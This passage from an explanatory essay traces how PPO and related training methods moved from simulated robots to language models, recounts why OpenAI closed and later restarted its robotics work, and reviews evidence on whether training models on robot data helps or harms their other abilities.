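Suppose the walker applied a torque that worked well, with A = 2, and the update has made that torque 1.5 times as likely as before, so r = 1.5. The unclipped value is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0. With ε = 0.2, the clip function lowers r to 1.2, which gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller value, 2.4. Making the torque even more likely would leave the value at 2.4, so this term no longer pushes the torque's probability up.

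Suppose a language model wrote the word "therefore" in an answer that scored well, again with A = 2, and the update has raised the word's probability from 20% to 30%. The ratio *r* is 1.5, and the value is again 2.4. The only difference is that *r* is a ratio of probability densities for the walker, because torques vary continuously, and a ratio of ordinary probabilities for the language model.

If the action was bad, with A = −2, the unclipped value is −3.0 and the clipped value is −2.4. PPO again uses the smaller number, −3.0, so training still pushes the action's probability down. The formula therefore limits the gain from a large change but includes the full loss from a harmful one.

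Schulman and colleagues chose this formula by comparing several versions on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that used a penalty for large changes averaged 0.74, and a version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random.

In 2022, OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model was trained to predict their rankings. PPO then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model rated higher.

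### From PPO to reasoning models

To work out the advantage, PPO usually trains another network that estimates how well the policy should do from each situation. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares several answers to the same question instead. For answer *i* with reward Rᵢ, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

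Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one has about −0.58. GRPO then puts these advantages into PPO's min and clip expression, along with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model (*ReSkill*, 2026). Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so rewarding a right answer also makes any false starts in it more likely.

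GRPO clips each token separately, even though the reward is for the whole answer, and *SignalReasoner* (2026) explains that this mismatch adds noise to training. GSPO (2025) instead calculates one ratio for an answer of *T* tokens, which is the *T*th root of the product of the token ratios. For three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, the combined ratio is about 1.11. When the advantage is positive and ε is 0.2, GRPO would clip the first token, but GSPO would clip nothing.

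This line of methods is already used in continual learning outside robotics. *ACLArena* (2026) trains language agents on a sequence of tasks and uses GSPO at every stage, on the expectation that it will be more stable when an agent has to take many steps. Some recent methods set different limits on increases and decreases in probability, but the principle is the same. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) analyses a version in which a good answer stops contributing to the reward part of the update once its probability has risen far enough.

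The sample settings for training a language model with GSPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still set ε to 0.2, the value that did best on the simulated robots. The formula's path from those robots to reasoning models is clear, because each new method kept most of the previous one and changed a specific part.

### DAgger and on-policy distillation

DAgger has a weaker connection to current language models. In DAgger, an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner itself reaches. The counterpart in language models is *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model supplies next-token probabilities for a student model's own partial answers.

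Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, name DAgger as an earlier response to the same problem. They add that an expert's corrections help only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A driving instructor can usually steer a car back into its lane, but a language model acting as the expert may give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a learner's wrong line of algebra.

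Training on the student's own answers helps language models. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* trained a small model, the student, on mathematics using the teacher's probabilities at points in answers written by either the student or the teacher. Using the student's answers instead of the teacher's raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points overall, and by about 3.6 points when training covered long answers.

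However, on-policy distillation matches DAgger exactly in only one version, in which the student learns to reproduce all the options to which the teacher gives a high probability. The usual version penalises the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* shows that this is closer to reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek uses the usual version. The company trains specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming with GRPO, then merges more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. For the distillation method, the paper cites work on language models from 2024 and 2025.

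The version that matches DAgger may deserve more attention. In one comparison, the usual version produced a model that scored about 45% on a mathematics test, but further training with GRPO reduced this to about 36%. The model from the DAgger-like version scored about 40% before GRPO and about 45% after.

DAgger's origin in robotics is also doubtful. Its inventors, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, tested it in 2011 on two video games and on handwriting recognition. Later variants dealt with when an expert should take over from a learner, which is a practical concern for anyone supervising a robot. *UOPD* (2026), which covers when a teacher should intervene in a language agent's work, cites three of these variants. The citations suggest some continuing influence but don't show that the newer method depended on the older ones. Researchers adopted PPO's formula itself, but what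 they share with DAgger is mostly an idea they could have reached from the problem alone.

### Physical robots, simulated robots and games

PPO's history is good evidence that robot-like problems can produce useful methods, but much weaker evidence that physical robots can. The swimmer, hopper and walker existed only in a physics simulator. One of the two versions of TRPO has to return the robot to an exact earlier state and try a different action, which is usually possible only in simulation. Schulman and colleagues compared the versions of PPO on simulated robots because those tasks took little computing power. OpenAI used PPO to train a physical robot hand only after the algorithm had been developed.

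The TRPO paper also includes tests on seven Atari games and the PPO paper on 49, so a researcher who cared only about games could have developed either algorithm. But the results on games were less impressive than those on simulated robots. TRPO beat earlier methods on only some of the games. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30 of the 49 games, but by the end of training an existing algorithm, ACER, led in 28 games to PPO's 19. Without the simulated robots, researchers would have had less reason to prefer PPO, so control problems deserve some of the credit.

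One reason for the difference is that a joystick has a short list of possible moves, so an algorithm can estimate the value of each one, while a torque can take any value within a range. A policy-gradient algorithm can handle torques by learning a probability distribution over them. Language models produce text from a fixed vocabulary, so training them doesn't require a method for continuous actions. Developers used PPO for language models because it made stable updates to a large network.

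The *rA* term in that part of the method comes from theoretical work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002. Schulman and colleagues also acknowledge similar updates by earlier researchers, including Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal, who had used policy gradients to teach robots motor skills. Robotics therefore contributed to this line of research before TRPO, alongside more abstract work on reinforcement learning.

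Developers would probably have found another way to train language models if PPO had never existed. The penalty-based version was not far behind on the robot tasks. Clipping also matters only when developers use the same batch of answers for more than one update, because on the first update the old and new policies are identical, so *r* equals 1 and there is nothing to clip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that generating answers is the most resource-intensive step in training, which makes reusing them valuable. PPO may therefore have made training more efficient and stable sooner, rather than making it possible.

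### The problem of selecting successes

A*, STRIPS and PPO are famous because they spread to other areas of AI. A history that starts from them will make robotics look unusually productive, because it leaves out robot methods that were used only in robotics and advances that began in other fields.

Some of Shakey's methods stayed mostly within robotics. Nilsson's examples of where its layered control software was used are a spacecraft and an underwater vehicle, and its techniques for carrying out plans reliably went mainly into other robots. Its method of mapping a room with squares of different sizes spread to computer-aided design, but was never as widely used as A*. Shakey was also unusually influential, so the share of ideas that spread from an ordinary robotics laboratory is probably much lower.

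Many of the most important advances in AI did not come from robotics. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. Large-scale pretraining of language models grew out of research on predicting text. Distillation began with classification tasks, where a model assigns labels to examples.

Tracing the origins of each part of a current model's training is a fairer test than listing famous robot projects, because the model's developers didn't choose their methods to show the influence of robotics. DeepSeek's model is a transformer pretrained on a very large amount of text. The company then trained specialists with GRPO and merged them by distillation. Only GRPO traces clearly back to work on simulated robots. Distillation has a partial link through DAgger, and the transformer and pretraining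 have none. One model can't establish how often AI methods in general come from robotics.

The parts also differ in importance. GRPO can improve a model only if some of the model's answers are better than others. If a model with no pretraining tried the mathematics problem four times, it would almost certainly fail every time. All four rewards would be 0, so no answer would have an advantage over the group and the model would learn nothing from them. The method with roots in simulated robots became useful for reasoning only after pretraining had produced models that sometimes got the answer right.

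## Why did OpenAI close its robotics team and start another?

OpenAI's mission is to build AGI, so it has had to decide whether robotics is a good use of its researchers' time. The company did robotics research in its early years, stopped in October 2020 and has been building a new team since January 2025. Most robotics companies would build robots even if this didn't help general AI, but OpenAI's first team had to justify itself by its contribution to general AI. Its leaders later explained why that contribution was not enough.

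### The robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

In July 2018, OpenAI presented Dactyl, a system that used a humanoid robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a chosen orientation. The hand can move in 24 independent ways, compared with seven for a typical robot arm. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) explains that learning on the physical hand would have taken years of practice. A simulator could provide that practice quickly, but none accurately reproduced the rubber fingertips or the forces of contact.

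The team therefore trained the policy on many different inaccurate simulations, a technique called *domain randomisation*. For each attempt, the simulator multiplied the block's weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and the friction of surfaces by one between 0.7 and 1.3 (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*). A policy that works under all these combinations has a good chance of working on the real hand too. The network also had a memory, so it could use the first few movements to adjust to the block's weight.

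On the physical hand, the policy typically reached 13 target orientations in a row before it dropped the block or ran out of time, while a policy trained without randomisation typically reached none. Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience in a single simulation but about a hundred years with full randomisation, which OpenAI's computers got through in 50 hours.

In October 2019, the team had the same hand solve a Rubik's Cube. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the hard part was turning them without dropping the cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that automatically sets the ranges within which the simulation's settings vary randomly. Training starts with a single simulation. If the policy does well at the edge of a range, such as the highest friction so far, the algorithm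 widens the range, and if it does badly, the algorithm narrows it. The task gets harder as the policy improves. According to VentureBeat, the best version solved the cube in 20% to 60% of attempts, and it could keep going when the researchers put a leather glove on the hand.

Akkaya and colleagues also found signs that the network had learned how to adapt while in use. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team, said in the *Wojciech Zaremba* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that if one side of the cube was stiff, the network stored this in its memory and the hand pressed harder. This is related to continual learning but more limited, because the network's weights stayed fixed. It adjusted to a particular cube without permanently learning a new skill.

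### Which way the infrastructure flowed

OpenAI trained the hand with Rapid, its software for running PPO on many machines at once. Some machines run copies of the simulation and collect experience, while others use that experience to update the policy. OpenAI also used Rapid to train OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that they used the same implementation for the hand "without any modifications".

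This is a clear case of robotics and other AI sharing infrastructure, but the infrastructure came from the game. OpenAI later wrote that it had created Rapid to build OpenAI Five. The game also required the software to run at a much larger scale. When OpenAI (2018) introduced the Dota system that June, the system was training on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips, while the hand needed 6,144 cores and eight chips. The Rubik's Cube policy, which trained for several months, used only about 29,000 cores and 64 chips.

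PPO came from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2018, OpenAI said it had completed a full cycle of developing a learning algorithm, scaling it up on hard simulated tasks and applying the result to the real world. It called repeating this cycle at greater scale its primary route to AGI. The physical robot came last in the cycle, as a test of methods that already worked elsewhere.

It is harder to tell whether the game team got randomisation from the robotics team or the other way round. When OpenAI announced the hand, it mentioned that domain randomisation had also helped to train OpenAI Five, which might suggest that the game team borrowed the technique. A month earlier, OpenAI had explained that its first Dota agent, in March 2017, could beat scripted opponents but not people. The agent started beating people after the game team began to vary the characters' health and speed during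 training. According to OpenAI, the robotics team was applying similar techniques at the same time. Both announcements list Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as authors, so either team could easily have learned from the other.

### Why OpenAI closed the first team

Zaremba disclosed the closure, which OpenAI had not announced, in a podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the interview that July. Zaremba's main explanation was a shortage of data. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning on data generated by its own systems. By 2021, Zaremba believed that pretraining gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and nobody had a large collection of robot experience to pretrain on.

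The figure of 100 was an informal estimate comparing two ways of training a model, not two fields of research. Zaremba's argument would be much weaker if robots had as much data as language models do. He still believed in the team's approach to robotics and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company, but he thought some components were missing for a company whose goal was AGI.

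Robots were also awkward to experiment on. They needed maintenance, and the team could not copy them a million times or repeat a test exactly. One colleague consistently got much better results than everyone else with the same policy, and the team eventually found that the colleague's faster laptop was hiding a timing bug.

The need for speed also limited what kind of AI the team could build. Zaremba wanted to give enormous networks plenty of time to compute and hoped to build a system whose answers were worth a five-minute wait, but a robot hand has to react before it drops the cube. When Weights & Biases asked for an underrated research topic, Zaremba chose models that adjust how much computation they use on a problem, perhaps through an inner monologue. Reasoning models now do something very similar. In this respect, working on robots conflicted with an idea that later proved extremely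 valuable.

OpenAI's spokesperson gave VentureBeat a slightly different reason, saying that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, had led to faster progress in the company's reinforcement learning research. On this account, OpenAI was using the robot hand to develop reinforcement learning and had found a better way to do it. OpenAI kept PPO, a method from the robotics work, and used it for InstructGPT.

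Money may have mattered too. VentureBeat pointed out that robotics is expensive and that OpenAI was turning to work with obvious commercial uses, such as GPT-3, the language model it had licensed to Microsoft. The robots had no obvious commercial use. Bob McGrew, who worked on both hand projects and later became OpenAI's head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company had pursued the projects to demonstrate the power of machine learning, not for commercial reasons.

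All these explanations concern what the researchers could have achieved by doing something else. Suppose ten researchers could bring general AI forward by one month by working on robots, or by six months by working on language models. A company that wanted general AI soon should close its robotics team, even though the team's work helps other areas of AI. The closure is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought robotics was the slower route, but it doesn't show that robotics contributed nothing.

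The same comparison favours robotics for someone who would prefer general AI to arrive later. OpenAI moved the team to other projects when it stopped the robot work, and by the time of the Lex Fridman interview Zaremba was running its language and code-generation teams. If those researchers had kept working on the robot hand, work on language models might have gone a little more slowly.

### Did the robot work help other projects?

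Zaremba said he did not regret the robotics work, because it had given OpenAI "plenty of insights for other projects". McGrew told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that some of the team's ideas "later played into large language models". Neither gave examples, so their claims are too vague to check. Both were in a position to know, but they were also talking about their own work.

The Rubik's Cube paper has one possible example. The team had been training the same policy for months and wanted to change the network's design without losing that progress. They let a new network control the simulated hand while the old one acted as its teacher, which is essentially on-policy distillation. Akkaya and colleagues describe the approach as being in the spirit of DAgger.

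OpenAI's roboticists had a working version of a technique that later became important for language models. But they had adapted it from published research, which anyone working on language models could also read. Showing that their version made a difference would require finding a later OpenAI project that reused their code or credited their results.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the hand's policy, trained with PPO, learned much better when it chose each joint's movement from 11 fixed options than when it could choose any value in a range. A language model likewise chooses each token from a fixed list, so the result might have encouraged OpenAI to try PPO on text. But the company did not need a robot to find out that PPO worked with fixed options, because OpenAI Five was already using it that way.

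The robotics work more likely influenced later AI research through the researchers themselves. Jerry Tworek, who co-wrote the Rubik's Cube paper, later worked on the research that produced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Training o1 required large-scale reinforcement learning, and months spent keeping a huge training run going must have been useful preparation. But researchers could have learned much the same from the Dota project. Zaremba said the surprise there was how well existing methods worked once OpenAI scaled them up, which is probably the most important lesson from either project for language models.

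On McGrew's view of what general AI requires, a large contribution from robotics is unlikely. He named three fundamental ideas: transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning. The first two came from research on language. He dated serious work on reasoning at OpenAI to 2021, after the robotics team had closed, and said the work was needed because a model has to work through a problem before answering. Robotics may have supplied some of the skills and tools for that work, but he did not credit robotics with the idea.

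### The new team

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later blamed the timing, telling Bill Gates on a podcast that "we started robots too early" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He added that OpenAI was starting to invest in promising robot hardware made by others. OpenAI began to rebuild its own team a year later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, Altman said the new team grew out of a research programme on world simulation led by Aditya Ramesh. The programme also absorbed the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after the company shut down the app.

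In 2021, Zaremba described two developments that could make robotics take off: a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, and a video model as powerful as the text models of the time. The new team is pursuing both. It has the video research, and in the job advertisement *Operations Program Manager*, OpenAI seeks someone to run its data-collection facilities. OpenAI has also changed its approach to simulation. The first team made up for its simulations' poor realism by varying them, whereas the advertisement *Simulation Realism Engineer* is for someone to close the gaps between simulation and reality.

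McGrew gave another reason why robotics had become more attractive. His team spent years teaching a robot hand to manipulate one object, while a company such as Physical Intelligence could now teach robots a wide range of jobs, including folding laundry, in months. Language models now let people describe tasks easily, and modern vision systems recognise what is in front of the robot. Advances in other areas of AI therefore explain much of OpenAI's return to robotics, so the restart is a better example of other AI research helping robotics than of robotics helping other AI research.

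OpenAI still links its robots to AGI. Another job advertisement, *Prototyping Lab Technician, Robotics*, describes the team as "pushing towards AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world settings". This could mean that building robots will help to create general AI, or only that OpenAI wants general AI to be able to control robots.

A 2026 interview with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the second reading more likely (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Brockman said text models would reach AGI. If he is right, OpenAI does not need robots to get there. He also described Sora as a different branch of technology from the GPT models, built very differently, and said OpenAI was continuing the Sora research in the context of robotics. Having two branches makes spillover harder, because an improvement to a Sora-like model will not automatically carry over to a GPT model. Ideas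 and data could still cross between them, and The Decoder speculates that OpenAI's real aim may be training data and alternative approaches to AI.

OpenAI may also simply want to sell robots. It wants its first ones to help skilled workers build infrastructure, and eventually wants everyone to have a personal robot. Engadget's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* reports that Altman has confirmed the company will build a humanoid, and that he expects "a cool demo in 2027" but no robots walking the streets until a few years after that. He considers the robot's brain more important than the details of its body, but OpenAI's 27 robotics openings include jobs in motor design, manufacturing and supply chains. It would hardly need its own supply chain if it only wanted robot data to improve its chatbots. eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* notes that Tesla,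 Nvidia and many startups are competing in the same market.

The restart is weaker evidence about spillover to other fields than the closure was. In 2020, OpenAI gave up robotics research that its researchers believed in because it thought other work would lead to AGI sooner. OpenAI is now much larger and can pursue robotics alongside language models, and it could have good reasons to do so even if its leaders expected no benefit to the GPT models.

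Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it develops both a general model, Gemini, and a family of robot models, Gemini Robotics. It built the robot models on Gemini, so the general model clearly helped the robot models. To show that the robot work also improved Gemini, the company would need a controlled comparison of Gemini with and without the robot work, on tasks such as writing code.

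## Does training on robot data help or harm a model's other abilities?

Training on robot data has mostly improved models on questions very similar to those in the training data. There is little sign so far that it improves unrelated abilities such as programming. Training a model to output movements can also badly damage its ability to answer questions.

Whether robot data helps or harms a model's other abilities depends largely on its form. Researchers can use a recording of a robot to write questions with text answers, such as "Is the gripper holding the cup?", or to train a model to reproduce the robot's movements. The reported gains come from training on questions, and the most severe losses come from training on movements.

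### What PaLM-E kept and lost

In an early large experiment at Google, Driess, Xia and colleagues (*PaLM-E*, 2023) connected the language model PaLM to a network that processes images, then trained the combined model, PaLM-E, on a mixture of general and robot data. PaLM-E wrote plans for robots in words, and separate policies produced the movements. For example, if asked to help with a spilled drink, it might write instructions to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the user.

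The largest version scored 66.1% on OK-VQA, a test of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. PaLI, a Google model trained without robot data, scored 64.5% after special training for that test. PaLI scored higher on another visual test, VQAv2, with 84.3% to the largest version's 80.0%. The two models differ in many ways, so neither result isolates the effect of robot data.

The PaLM-E models, especially the smaller ones, did worse at language than the PaLM models they started from. Driess and colleagues compared each pair on 21 language tests. In four, the model has to produce the answer itself, for instance by naming a person in reply to a trivia question. In most of the others, the model chooses between given answers.

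| Size of the original PaLM model | Producing answers: before and after | Other language tests: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.4 → 4.1 | 64.7 → 55.0 |
| 62 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | 72.3 → 69.2 |
| 540 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | 78.2 → 78.5 |

The smallest PaLM model lost 87% of its score for producing answers, and the largest lost about 4%. A bigger network probably has more room to learn something new without losing abilities it already has. If so, today's robot models are especially vulnerable to this loss because they are small. The vision-language model inside π0.7, for example, is half the size of the smallest PaLM.

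The robot data may not have caused these losses, though. It made up only 8.9% of the training mixture. More than half was a single collection of images and text from the web, and just 0.5% was plain text, from Wikipedia. Training heavily on captioned photographs could make a language model worse at trivia even without robot data. Driess and colleagues did not train a version on the same mixture without the robot data, which would have separated the two causes.

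They did run the opposite comparison, training on robot data with and without the general data. When the model had only 320 examples of each of two robot planning tasks, adding the rest of the mixture raised its success rate from about 32% to about 74%. This is strong evidence that general data helps robots, but it doesn't show whether robot data helps anything else.

### Turning robot recordings into questions

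In *Robo2VLM*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) set out to test how robot data affects vision-language models. They created questions for these models from 176,139 recordings of people steering robots. A robot's sensors record details that a photograph may not show clearly, such as how far the gripper is open, where the arm is and how hard it is pressing. Software can use these measurements to work out the right answer to a question such as "Is this a stable grasp?" without a person labelling the picture. This is a practical way to use the kind of data that Levine says the internet lacks.

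The method produced over 3 million questions, from which the researchers selected 684,710. They then trained LLaVA 1.6, a VLM with about 7 billion parameters, on up to 50,000 of them. The model's accuracy rose from 29.34% to 80.24% on questions about whether a robot could reach an object, and from 47.65% to 68.03% on questions about whether the robot had completed its task.

These gains are large, but every test question came from the same collection as the training questions. LLaVA may have learned about reaching and grasping, or it may have learned the collection's typical wording and which answers tend to be right. Neither would count as transfer out of robotics, because the test images also show robots.

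Another result in the same paper makes the gain look less impressive, because the knowledge needed to answer the questions about reaching was evidently available from other data. Qwen 2.5 VL, a general model of similar size, scored 55.63% on them without any of this training. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step before answering, it scored 90%, higher than LLaVA after training on 50,000 robot questions.

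Some skills hardly improved. People could identify the direction from the gripper to an object 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues report 19.42% for the trained LLaVA, about what guessing among five answers would give. They suggest that a single image may not contain enough depth information.

In *RoboReason*, Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026) included a test from outside their own collection. They used robot recordings to make three kinds of puzzle: putting shuffled video frames in order, ranking objects by their distance from the camera, and listing objects from left to right. They trained six versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general VLM, each on about 8,900 examples of one kind of puzzle, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

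Supervised fine-tuning improved the skill it targeted. Accuracy at sorting three items rose from 18% to about 51% for video frames, from 22% to 32% for distance and from 54% to 61% for left-to-right order. But none of the six trained models improved on SAT, a test of spatial reasoning built by other researchers. Two matched the original model's score of 70.67%, and four scored one or two percentage points lower. Judging by the scores, the test appears to have had 150 questions, so the largest drop would be three questions. This is better read as no detectable change than as harm.

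Five of the six models got worse at multiple-choice questions about why real robots had failed at a task. When the models had to answer similar questions in their own words, the three trained with supervised fine-tuning improved by about one point and the three trained with GRPO declined.

Errors in the training data may have weakened the effect, so cleaner data might transfer better. For the distance puzzle, software estimated the right order, and a person who checked a sample found at least one object in the wrong place in about 27% of cases. But sorting video frames is very close to spatial reasoning, and if learning it does not help there, it seems unlikely to help with algebra.

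### Does robot data help a model understand driving?

Driving is a useful test of near transfer. A driving model needs to estimate distances and predict movement, as a household robot does, but the scenes look quite different. In two studies involving the Chinese company Xiaomi, researchers trained models on both kinds of scenes.

In *MiMo-Embodied*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started from MiMo-VL, a general VLM with 7 billion parameters. Their robot-related data were questions about where to grasp objects, how to plan chores and how things are arranged in space. They trained separate versions of the model on this data, on driving data and on both, and averaged the scores within each field.

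| Data added to MiMo-VL | Robot-related tests | Driving tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot-related only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on robot-related data alone did not improve driving performance. Adding it to the driving data reduced the driving score by 2.2 points, while adding driving data to the robot-related data raised the robot score by 1.8 points. These figures show at most a small benefit in one direction, although the paper's summary says the two fields reinforce each other.

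The robot data may not have caused the 2.2-point fall either. Hao and colleagues kept the total amount of training roughly equal, so the model trained on both robot data and driving had less training on driving. The four-stage version did best at everything, but it also received worked examples of reasoning and a round of reinforcement learning, so it is impossible to tell how much of its improvement came from combining the fields or from the order of training.

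Another result in the same paper may be an example of far transfer. The finished model did better on MMMU-Pro, a test of image-based questions from many academic subjects. Its score rose from 42.37% to 52.08% on the standard version, and from 35.95% to 45.84% on a version that puts the question inside the image. Hao and colleagues take such gains as a sign that their specialised training also strengthened general abilities.

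The extra reasoning examples and reinforcement learning are a more likely explanation. Both are standard ways to improve a model on hard questions, and the starting checkpoint was labelled as supervised fine-tuning. The first stage also included general data on documents, charts, mathematics and science. Hao and colleagues did not report MMMU-Pro scores for the version trained on robot-related data alone, so we can't tell how many of the 10 points, if any, came from that data. Scores on the other general visual tests changed much less, and two fell slightly.

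The "robot-related" data included images and videos that no robot recorded. In some tasks the model had to point at objects in ordinary web images, and in others it answered questions about first-person videos of people cooking. Training on this collection raised the average score on spatial tests from 55.3 to 61.0, but some of that gain may have come from the non-robot data.

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *XEmbodied*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on driving and robot data, then repeated the training once without the driving data and once without the robot data. The difference between the full version and the one trained without robot data is an estimate of what the robot data added.

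The effect varies a great deal between tests. On LingoQA, which consists of questions about driving videos, training on robot data raised the score from 58.5 to 64.8. On DriveBench, which also measures how reliably a model answers questions about traffic, it lowered the score from 51.46 to 49.07. Across nine tests that mostly use street scenes, scores rose on four and fell on five.

On one of the four, a test of spatial reasoning in traffic called SURDS, the score rose from about 39 before training to 82 after training on both driving and robot data. The score was 32 with driving data alone and 39 with robot data alone, so neither helped by itself. The two could in principle supply different parts of one skill, but the jump could also have a mundane cause, such as the model starting to give its answers in the format the test expects. Qian and colleagues do not investigate the cause, and a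 single result this odd is weak evidence.

Their paper says the finished model keeps its general knowledge. But all 16 tests in the paper concern driving, robots or space, so the model could have become much worse at history or programming without anyone noticing.

### How training on movements overwrites a model

Every model described so far in this section answered in words. Training a model to control a robot's motors is riskier for its other abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* reports that a model's score on a visual test fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Co-training, which mixes in general data, also failed to preserve the ability. Driving models can lose other abilities too. In a 2026 study, question-answering scores fell from 29.2% to 11.1% in one case and 7.0% in another.

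This is compatible with the earlier finding that pretrained VLAs are surprisingly resistant to forgetting, because that experiment measured whether a robot model could still do its old robot tasks after learning new ones. A model can retain robot skills, such as opening a drawer, while losing the ability to describe what is in the drawer.

The damage happens because a neural network stores its abilities in shared weights. During training on movements, the following steps repeat many thousands of times:

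1. The model receives a camera image and a command, and predicts a movement.
2. Software compares the prediction with the movement in the recording and calculates an error, called the loss.
3. It works out how a small change to each weight would affect that loss.
4. It changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, including weights that the model also uses to answer questions.

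If the training data contains only movements, training doesn't measure whether the model can still answer questions. It will make a change that slightly improves the robot's grip even if that change severely damages the model's ability to use French.

A model with a single weight, *w*, shows the effect. Suppose its losses on text and on movements are:

text loss = (w − 1)²

movement loss = (w − 3)²

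Pretraining on text has left *w* at 1, where the text loss is 0 and the movement loss is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each step, the first step of training on movements raises *w* to 1.4. The movement loss falls to 2.56, and the text loss rises to 0.16. If training continues, *w* approaches 3, where the movement loss is 0 and the text loss is 4.

A real model has billions of weights, so there is often a setting that suits both tasks. Suppose the toy model had a second weight, *v*, that affected only movements, making the movement loss (w + v − 3)². With w = 1 and v = 2, both losses would be 0. Having more weights may be part of why the largest PaLM-E forgot so little. But ordinary training won't necessarily find that solution, because changing *w* reduces the movement loss just as quickly as changing *v*.

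The way a VLA outputs movements can increase the harm to its other abilities. Some VLAs divide the range of each movement into small steps and give every step its own token. The right answer to every prompt in the robot data is then a string of movement tokens. After enough training, the model may answer any prompt with them, including a question about a photograph.

Other VLAs, such as π0.5, use a separate action expert. If the expert starts with random weights, its early errors are large and come mostly from its own lack of training. Unless the developers prevent it, training also adjusts the VLM to reduce those errors, which changes weights that were working well.

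### Is the knowledge gone, or only the ability to put it into words?

A score of 0.04% suggests that the model had almost stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it was producing movement tokens instead, and that it might still be able to recognise a dog. A model that had forgotten what dogs look like but could still answer questions would usually get some of them right by luck.

PaLM-E's results partly fit this explanation. The smallest version's scores fell far more on tests where it had to produce an answer than on the others. In one such test, LAMBADA, the model only has to supply the last word of a passage, and its score fell from 57.8% to 1.4%. The drop seems to come more from training the model to write other kinds of text than from lost knowledge.

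However, multiple-choice scores can make a loss look smaller than it is, because guessing gets some answers right. In Winogrande, a model chooses which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing scores about 50%. The smallest model fell from 68.3% to 55.3%, which cut its lead over guessing by about 70%, from 18.3 points to 5.3. The test requires no writing, so the model had probably lost some understanding too.

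π0.5's trouble with unfamiliar objects when Black and colleagues left out web data also suggests that more than words is at stake. They judged the robot by what it did, so an inability to chat would not explain the failure. It had either forgotten what those objects were or missed the chance to learn about them from the web data.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether a model has lost knowledge or only access to it. They could compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" instead of relying on its written answer. They could also train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to see whether that activity still distinguishes dogs from cats. Finally, they could retrain the model briefly on a few hundred unrelated questions. If its old knowledge came back, the retraining must have restored access to it, because a few hundred unrelated questions could not have retaught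 it.

If training on robot data makes a model lose the habit of answering in words, a developer can easily repair it, but if the model loses knowledge, the developer may have to repeat expensive training. The difference also matters when looking for spillover, because a model might learn something valuable from robot data and be unable to show it on a written test.

### Ways to prevent the damage

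One remedy is to describe the robot's movements in ordinary words and numbers instead of special codes, as *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does. Since the model can already write such sentences, its weights need to change less. In the toy model, this would be like moving the best setting for movements from 3 to 1.5. Training on movements alone would then leave a text loss of 0.25 instead of 4.

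Having a model output its robot plans as text does not fully protect its other abilities. PaLM-E produced all its plans as text, and its smaller versions still lost much of their ability to answer questions. Text is also a slow way to control a motor that needs new instructions many times a second.

Co-training changes the weights to suit both the general data and the robot data. If text and movements count equally in the toy model, *w* settles at 2, and each loss is 1. If text counts for 90%, *w* settles at 1.2. The text loss is then 0.04, but the movement loss is still 3.24. Developers have to choose how much of one ability to give up for the other, unless the model is large enough to avoid the conflict.

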